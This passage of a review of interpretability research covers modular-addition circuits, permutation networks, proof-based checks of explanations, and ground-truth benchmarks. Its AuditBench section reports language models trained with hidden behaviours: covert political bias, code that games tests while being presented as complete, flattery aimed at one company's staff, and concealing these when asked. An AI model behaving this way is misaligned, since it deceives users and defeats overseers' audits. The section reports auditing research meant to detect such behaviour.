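| 2 | 0.87 | 0.84 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | **1** | **0.97** | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.87 | −0.84 | **1** | 0 |

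For 7 + 8, both accounts give 3 the highest score. For 1 + 7, however, the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The pizza method then gives every answer a score of zero, so a network that uses it needs more than one circle.

On a 12-hour dial, extra circles only partly solve the problem. A circle with *k* = 60° narrows the answer to 8 or 2, but no pizza circle can separate those two. A dial with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, so extra circles solve the problem there. For instance, 5 and 34 are nearly opposite on the circle with the smallest *k*, where the pizza factor is only 0.027, but they almost coincide on a circle with twice that *k*, where the factor is 0.999.

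Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of network. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, and behaved more like the clock algorithm. The other had fixed attention, which always gave the two numbers equal weight, and behaved like the pizza algorithm. When they removed all but one of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between *a* and *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. For each circle on its own, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

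The two formulas are so similar that a fairly good fit to either is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when the scores come from one formula, the other still explains 81% of the variation. A better test is whether adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explains more of the variation. Adding it raised the share explained by 19 percentage points for artificial pizza scores, but by at most 0.12 points for the networks trained in that study, so those networks look much more like clocks.

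### How the middle layer doubles an angle

In the pizza account, the network has to double an angle, because the midpoint of *a* and *b* lies at half the angle of their sum. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the middle layer of neurons does this by running every input through it, but they did not explain how.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found an explanation in the way the neurons are arranged. Each neuron works mainly on one circle and has its own angle φ, which shifts its response to the input. The corresponding shift in its effect on the output is almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Yip and colleagues recognised this as numerical integration, in which one estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

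∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

where φ runs once round the circle and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. For 7 + 8 on the 12-hour dial, the area is 0.67 for the answer 3 and 0.58 for its neighbours, 2 and 4. The area has to be multiplied by the pizza factor to give the score.

Yip and colleagues also explained why supposed pizza networks can produce scores that look like a clock's. The networks use secondary frequencies, each twice a main one, to compensate where the pizza factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that could compensate this way, but thought they were mostly left over from an earlier stage of training.

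*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sum over neurons as a vote. A network with 512 neurons learned to add on a dial with 23 numbers. Each neuron favours the right answer but also adds errors that depend on its angle, and most of these errors cancel if the angles are evenly spread. In an idealised version of the network, where every circle has equal weight, the scores for 5 + 9 are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer, 14, 4.75 for each of two false peaks, at 10 (5 + 5) and 18 (9 + 9), and −1 for the other 20 numbers. The false peaks come from the pizza factor, which is squared in this version.

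The calculation assumes that neurons square their inputs, but the network's neurons used ReLU. To test whether squaring was a fair substitute, the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring after training, and the network still got every answer right. When they used cubing instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than chance.

The integration and voting accounts rely on the same key facts, the even spread of angles and the doubling between input and output, and one could translate most of either account into the other. Their agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds idealised networks from square waves as well as smooth ones, and proves that all of them almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. Perfect accuracy therefore can't show which idealisation is closest to a real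 network.

### Is there one algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same algorithm. They base their argument on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour dial, with 12 counted as 0, the answer to 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder leaves 0, 3, 6 and 9 as candidates, the second leaves 3, 7 and 11, and only 3 is on both lists.

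This can't work exactly on a dial with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found, each step from one number to the next goes 17/59 of the way round. Seven steps come to 119/59, which is two full turns plus 1/59, so numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on this circle. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 will also respond strongly to 3, 17 and 24. These all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, although the neuron's response fades gradually instead of stopping at a boundary. Other circles group the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the one that scores well on all of them.

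If the theory is right, the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the dial, so squaring the number of hours should roughly double the number of circles. McCracken and colleagues found a close fit to this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, over a wide range of dial sizes.

But the theory unifies the earlier accounts partly by leaving out where they differ. It describes which groups of numbers the neurons pick out, but not whether the network computes its answer by adding angles or by averaging points. McCracken and colleagues call it a template that very different circuits can implement. A more general account covers more networks but predicts less about what an intervention on any one of them would do.

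In a follow-up paper, some of the same researchers deny that the circuits differ at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they took all the neurons that worked on a particular circle and plotted the neurons' combined inputs for every pair of numbers. If the clock network had already added the angles, the points would lie on the rim of a circle, but they filled a disc, as in the pizza network. A similar pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

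They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. Each number has its own circle, and the two circles together form the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut, so they regard all the networks as one family.

This is strong evidence against the original description of the clock network, since it comes from the network that Zhong and colleagues had described. But the plots show what enters the first layer of neurons, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from the final scores, which do differ between the two networks. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between *a* and *b*. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85, and the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976. The clock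 and pizza networks may well begin the calculation the same way and finish it differently, in which case their names describe the results better than the mechanism.

### Matrices or cosets?

A sharper dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other and, unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

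Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) and Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024) trained networks with the same structure on this task but came to different conclusions. Both accounts can explain the simplest part of the network, which deals with whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Combining two even or two odd permutations gives an even one, and combining one of each gives an odd one, just as with adding whole numbers.

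In an example from Stander and colleagues, a "sign neuron" receives +1 from the left permutation if it is even and −1 if it is odd. It receives the opposite from the right permutation. If both are even or both are odd, the contributions cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the left is even and the right is odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron is active. If the left is odd and the right is even, they add up to −2, and the neuron again outputs zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in this last case. The product is therefore odd only when one of the two neurons is active.

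Chughtai and colleagues would describe these neurons using a representation, which replaces each permutation with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. In the simplest useful representation, each matrix is a single number, +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the sign neurons compute the product of two such numbers. Stander and colleagues would describe the neurons using cosets, which are equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. The even permutations form a smaller group, and its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd permutations. In this description, the neurons compute which coset the product of two permutations belongs to.

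Both descriptions of the sign neurons are correct, but knowing whether the product is even or odd only narrows 120 possibilities to 60. The two accounts differ about how the network identifies the correct one among those 60.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network multiplies larger matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can represent any permutation of five objects. Its trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. To score a possible answer *c*, the network multiplies the matrices for *a*, for *b* and for the reverse of *c*, and takes the trace of the product. If *c* is correct, the three permutations cancel, all five objects stay in place and the trace is 4. If *c* is wrong by a single swap, three objects stay in place and the trace is 2.

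In their main network, the even–odd representation and this 4 × 4 representation together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they discarded the remaining variation, the loss on test examples fell by 70%, which suggests that the discarded part was mostly noise. The theory also includes the clock as a special case. The matrix for turning a dial is 2 × 2, and its trace is 2 cos *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*), twice the clock score.

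Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the one-number case. They think it narrows down the answer by checking where individual objects go. Suppose a neuron detects whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to some place *m*, and the second moves whatever is in some place *n* to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 only if *m* and *n* are the same.

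The neuron tests this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting the value for *m* from the value for *n*. The result is zero if the places match and nonzero otherwise. As with the sign neurons, a second neuron is needed to catch the negative results. The permutations that send place 5 to place 1 form a coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each starting place and destination, are enough to identify any permutation.

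The final scores can't easily show which algorithm the network uses, because counting cosets gives nearly the same scores as multiplying matrices. If *c* differs from the correct answer by one swap, both send three of the five objects to the same places, so they share three cosets of this kind. The trace is one less than this count. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this relationship, which explains why the scores would match the theory of Chughtai and colleagues even if the network never multiplied a matrix.

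Stander and colleagues therefore relied on evidence from inside the networks. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the group of permutations of six objects, more than 99% of the neurons took more uniform values within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of zero. This change should help a neuron that only needs to distinguish zero from other values. The loss fell, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

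### How the two accounts were joined

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. The networks had learned small sets of points, and the matrices only rearrange the points within each set. For permutations of four objects, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. Each matrix turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that it fits back into the same space, which permutes its four corners. The permutations that send a particular corner to the same position form a coset. The matrices and the cosets are therefore two aspects of the same structure.

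For S5, the main set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25 in total. The smallest set of points for another 4 × 4 representation has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. This difference explained why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the first representation much more often than the second, a result that had puzzled the researchers.

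This explanation is more complete than the earlier ones, but it could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues ran the interventions from the coset study on a network that they knew the coset account didn't fit, and got similar results. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. Wu and colleagues then used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof.

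### Testing an explanation with a proof

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) and is meant to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes far too long for larger networks. A good explanation of how the network works should make a shorter proof possible.

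Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The networks work by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. A proof that used part of this explanation needed only about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with the true figure of 99.9%. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%.

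Understanding a network makes a proof about it shorter by showing which cases are alike, so that one check can cover many inputs. It also makes the guarantee tighter, because the proof must allow for the worst case wherever something is unexplained. Suppose an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly scores the correct answer 5 points above any other. If the real network's gap can differ from this by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. If we can only prove that the difference is at most 6 points, the guarantee fails, even if the actual difference is tiny. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and a better explanation improves that trade-off. In effect, the method measures how well an explanation serves as a short, faithful summary.

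The proof must also hold if the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A false explanation can reduce this bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

For S5, brute force means checking 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations. In the idealised network that Wu and colleagues describe, symmetry makes every pair behave alike, so the program can check it with a single input. The program then works out how far the real network could depart from the idealised one. On 100 trained networks this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their program based on cosets only ever guaranteed an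 accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any network, and the explanation based on matrices did not cover how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

Even the new explanation guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did differ from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The test had exposed gaps in the explanation that were not apparent from the networks' accuracy.

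A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the fault may lie in the proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset account into a program. The successful proofs are convincing for those 45 networks, but a threefold saving on a task that takes two seconds has no practical value in itself. Extending the method will be difficult. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors can compound from one part of a network to the next until the guarantee is worthless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle for larger models is that people have so far written the proofs by hand.

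### What the interpreters brought with them

The interpreters had no design for any of these networks and didn't need one, but the mathematics they knew made a difference. Stander and colleagues plotted one neuron's activations and noticed that they formed a few tight clusters, which matched the cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. They then used a computer to compare every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5. Someone who had never heard of subgroups could have seen the same clusters, but would have had no list of subgroups to check them against.

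The mathematics each group knew doesn't fully explain what it found, though. Stander and colleagues knew representation theory and noticed early on that the activations were concentrated on particular representations. They disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about which pattern was the mechanism and which was a by-product. Wu and colleagues later found both patterns in every network they examined, including the ones they couldn't explain. So both earlier groups had correctly described a pattern but claimed too much for it.

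Mathematics can prove that an algorithm works, but not that a particular network uses it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the matrix method's correctness is a theorem, while its use by networks is an empirical finding. Theory is starting to explain some of the empirical part. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training almost always drives each neuron towards a single basic representation, whatever the group. The proof covers simple networks whose neurons square their inputs, trained on the complete multiplication table. It explains a pattern that both sides had already observed, so it does not decide between them.

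Even a correct general theory leaves something to find out about each network. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random seeds used different representations, and sometimes different numbers of them. They could list the circuits a network might contain, but had to inspect each network to see which of them it had learned.

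## Do the methods find the right answer when the design is known?

For most of the networks that combine permutations, nobody could look up which account was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on a system that somebody already understands. They apply the method without using the design, then compare the result with the design. The correct account, known independently of the method, is called the ground truth.

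### Shooting at radios

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio with the methods they use on cells. He suggested that they would get many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and record which damaged parts went with which faults, according to Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) similarly describes a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She picks out the few that can't display video properly, finds that they all have damage to the video card, and correctly concludes that video requires the card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

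Jonas and Kording carried out this kind of experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had reverse-engineered the processor by removing the casing from several chips with acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope, and tracing 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. The simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

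Computer science students learn that such a processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. For an addition, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit, which adds two numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

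### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after it loses part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" state, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail, while disabling any one of about as many others changed nothing. A further 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. A researcher could easily conclude that some of these 186 were specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

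The transistors that only one game happened to need do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add binary digits. Donkey Kong is a program stored in memory, which the processor reads one instruction at a time, so damaging the processor could not show where the game was. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but that was a poor guide to what those transistors do.

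Another common method is to record when a brain cell fires and look for something in the outside world that matches. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, as cells in the visual system are. But the researchers knew that none of their five examples was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. These transistors were probably busier at certain stages of the game, when the screen also happened to be brighter or darker. A probe on a neural network can mislead in the same way, by finding information that the network never uses.

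The wiring diagram was more informative. An algorithm that sorts brain cells by their connections was run on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. It separated transistors that store a value from those that mostly invert a signal and those that control the registers' access to shared wires. These groups match real differences in how the transistors are used. However, all the transistors are of one physical type, and the groups do not explain how the chip executes an instruction.

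Jonas and Kording used a statistical test called Granger causality to find out which regions of the chip influenced which. Under this test, one region counts as a cause of another if its past activity, added to the other's own, improves predictions of the other's future activity. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told the true connections from the false ones.

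Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip's operation, but the researchers could identify the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

### Why the methods failed

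The paper was controversial, as Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, and Jonas and Kording concede several points to its critics. They used classic methods that graduate students learn, and newer ones might do better. The inputs were also unsuitable. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick, so the researchers only saw the chip starting up. If they had made the chip perform the same calculation at every step, disabling transistors would have revealed much more about which ones did the calculating. Interpretability researchers can choose better inputs, such as two prompts that differ in a single respect.

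Jonas and Kording's most important concession is that their methods did not include any hypotheses about computation. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them. They did know this, but kept it out of the analysis. The relevant knowledge missing from the analysis was not exclusive to the 6502's designers, since many students of electrical engineering know several ways to build an adder.

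Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, draws a similar lesson, arguing that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures perform which computations. Seol thinks AI interpretability has the same problem and should solve it by giving the parts of an AI system different structures, suited to different jobs, before training begins. This argument is convincing about the chip but less so about networks. Seol describes activation patching as a way of mapping correlations in a network, but patching changes the network and measures the effect. Researchers also don't always need a theory before training. Those who studied permutation networks recognised patterns from group theory in the activations of trained networks.

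*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, questions the comparison between computers and brains. Engineers build computers in layers and deliberately hide the details of each layer from the others. Transistor designers and game programmers hardly think about each other's work, so there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a video game. Brains and neural networks have no such layers. Training adjusts a network's weights together, in small steps, to improve overall performance, and this may tie its parts more closely to things in the world. The post points out that similar methods have had more success with networks, where researchers have found many units with a recognisable meaning and manipulated them to change a network's behaviour predictably.

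The post offers this explanation as a guess, but it is plausible. If it is right, we can learn little from the chip about how often these methods will fail on neural networks. The chip does show that a result can look like a discovery and still be wrong. Jonas and Kording found that many of their measurements resembled those from real brains, and they could dismiss the brightness-tuned transistors only because they knew what the transistors did.

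### Turning a program into weights

A fairer test would use a neural network whose algorithm is already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make one. Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations change each symbol in a sequence separately. Others select certain positions and average their values, which is roughly what attention does. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". Khan and colleagues asked AI agents to explain a circuit that does this task. The program marks every "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the averages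 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile a program, Tracr

1. works out which operations depend on which;
2. lists the values that each operation could produce;
3. builds a small piece of network for each operation, using a library of parts that people made by hand;
4. arranges these pieces in layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on;
5. joins them into one model, in which every variable has its own place in the activations;
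6. writes out the model as tables of weights.

In this example, the network passes information between layers through 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input symbol, its position and a constant, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction. An attention operation computes the fraction by giving equal weight to every position so far. Anyone with the program knows what each activation is for.

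*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs of this kind with their compiled networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these networks, so failure would count against a method. Success would be much weaker evidence that a method works on trained transformers, because compiled weights are much simpler than trained ones. Most are zero, and no two variables share the same activations. They therefore recommend using the networks to test methods but not to develop them.

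Lindner and colleagues also regard their networks as a minimum test, but they warn that a good method might fail it because the method relies on something that only trained networks have. Sparse autoencoders may be an example, since a compiled network has no overlapping features for them to separate.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by packing the same variables into fewer activations. They froze the original weights and used gradient descent to learn only how to pack the variables together. The program that counts "x" still worked with 6 activations per position instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal activations no longer matched the original's, so the program no longer described the network exactly. The original network marked where each number should go by switching on one of several activations,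 one for each possible place, while the compressed network seemed to use the size of a single activation.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found a way to train a more natural network while keeping it close to a known program. They decide in advance which part of the network should perform each step of the program. They then apply activation patching to one step of the program and to the corresponding part of the network, and train the network to give the same answer as the altered program.

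Parts of the network outside the planned circuit could still affect its answers, so Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of those parts and penalise the network if its answer changes. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both tests every time on a separate set of examples.

Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 follow programs like those above, and one follows a simplified version of a published circuit for sentences such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do. One measure of the difference between two sets of weights is 0 when they have the same distribution. Compared with an ordinarily trained network, the compiled network that counts "x" scored 6.87, and the version that Gupta and colleagues trained scored 0.16.

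They tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models. Each method in effect ranks a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The best-known method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference to the output. Edge attribution patching saves time by using calculus to estimate the effects of all the connections at once, and a version with "integrated gradients" reduces the errors in these estimates. Subnetwork probing learns which whole parts of the network, or which individual connections, to keep. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The middle column gives the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen model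 beats the other method's score on another, and the p-value is the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if the two methods were equally good.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, whole parts | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
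| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC was clearly better than the first two methods, but the evidence does not show a clear difference between ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be wrong or incomplete. In the language model GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some parts outside the published circuit for the task about John and Mary affected the output more than some parts inside it. A method that included those outside parts would have scored lower, even though it may have been right to include them.

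But how these networks were made may also have affected the results. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the networks matched the program perfectly. Small gradients would handicap a method that depends on them, so it might do better on an ordinary network.

The ground truth is also somewhat uncertain. Training ensured that parts outside the circuit had no effect when researchers swapped in activations from another input. Gupta and colleagues also tried setting activations to zero. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the parts outside the circuit then changed at least 75% of the answers. Zero may be an abnormal value for the network, so this result does not prove that the circuit is wrong. The circuit reliably describes the network when activations are swapped, but perhaps not under other interventions.

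Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform only one task each, which also makes them unsuitable for testing sparse autoencoders. They still argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This claim is too strong, given their own finding about gradients. A method could fail on the small models because of a peculiarity that large models don't share.

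### Language models with planted behaviours

Nobody can write out a program for a whole language model, but researchers can train one to have a particular habit and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, to make 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some, for example, subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. Others, given an impossible programming problem, write code that only returns the answers the tests expect and present it as a complete solution. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

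In these tests, Sheshadri and colleagues know which behaviour they planted in a model, but they don't have an account of how its weights and activations produce that behaviour. The tests therefore measure whether an investigator can recognise a behaviour, which is only part of understanding a model.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model.

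Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, raised this figure the most. The best, at 58.0%, gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Another made the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the first words of the model's reply (51.6%). In all three, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned the results together. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques were no better than chat.

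White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, had mixed results and never did as well as the best black-box tools. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to alter the model's behaviour. On the versions of the models that were easier to question, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. On the versions that best resisted questioning, they lowered success by three or four percentage points.

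A white-box tool could still make a large difference in a particular case. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, the agent saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded 8 times. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, but 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

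In another behaviour, the models gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but another tool made the models write the user's messages, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 on another.

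### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could reveal useful evidence without making the agent more successful, sometimes because the agent didn't use it. In two thirds of the attempts where the simple version of text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Tools could also distract the agent. One kind of steering, meant to make models more honest, made them claim faults they did not have. The agent investigated these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, also distracted it, but less. When the agent read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of the time it tested ideas from the summaries, such as a self-preservation motive. Petri helped with some behaviours, including agreeing with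 users who were wrong, but overall success fell to 30.9%.

In other cases the agent saw the right evidence and misunderstood it. In one, the model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was writing the expected answers into its programs. In another, the Petri summaries correctly described the model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

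Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but finding the right one among so many possibilities is hard. Khan and colleagues found nearly the opposite with small circuits, where the stronger agents usually had sensible hypotheses but tested them badly. The tasks probably explain the difference. A circuit for counting or matching symbols could be doing only a limited number of things, but a language model could have almost any behavior.

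A better investigator might learn much more from the same evidence, so 58.0% is not an upper limit on what these tools can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help with tools. They also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four teams of human investigators found a model's hidden objective.

### From planted answers to learned ones

A planted behaviour may differ from one that a model picks up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with a short period of extra training on a narrow subject. They cite evidence that such training changes only a small and easily interpreted part of what a model represents, which could make the behaviour easier to find. In that earlier work, an AI agent could often identify the subject of the extra training by comparing a model's activations before and after it. This comparison requires a copy of the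 model from before the extra training, which the makers have and outsiders may not.

How a model learned its behaviour also affects which tools work. On models that had learned from documents, the tool that has the model continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. It helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and on the hardest of these no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. The tool may have succeeded partly by getting the models to reproduce something like their training documents, which would not exist for a behaviour that developed in another way.

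ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins developed differently, from a reward for nerdiness. Habits like this may depend on many small changes throughout a model, and AuditBench can't show how well the same tools would find them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models that learned their behaviours in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models will most resemble future advanced models.

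Whether a result carries over to ordinary networks depends on its cause. The small gradients in the InterpBench models may be a side effect of how researchers trained them, so a failure caused by those gradients is weak evidence about other networks. The problem in the Donkey Kong study is more general. Removing transistors gave misleading results because many different tasks used the same ones, which also seems true of most neurons in trained networks. If a model can no longer write French after a researcher removes a neuron, that doesn't show that the neuron is specific to French.

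Investigating an ordinary model is also harder than the agent's task in AuditBench, because the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find. Someone examining a newly trained model doesn't know how many unwanted behaviours it has, if any, or when to stop looking. Even in AuditBench, the answer key was incomplete because Sheshadri and colleagues had not removed Llama's existing quirks. The agent could therefore find a real problem that nobody had planted and get no credit for it.

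## How can an explanation be checked when no design exists?

Most trained networks contain no planted behaviour, so there is no known answer against which to check an explanation. If a researcher reports that a feature stands for economic development, the label may describe something the network learned, or it may only fit the texts the researcher happened to read. Researchers can test whether a method distinguishes these cases by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. If the method still produces convincing explanations, its explanations of trained networks are weaker evidence than they seem.

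### Explanations of untrained networks

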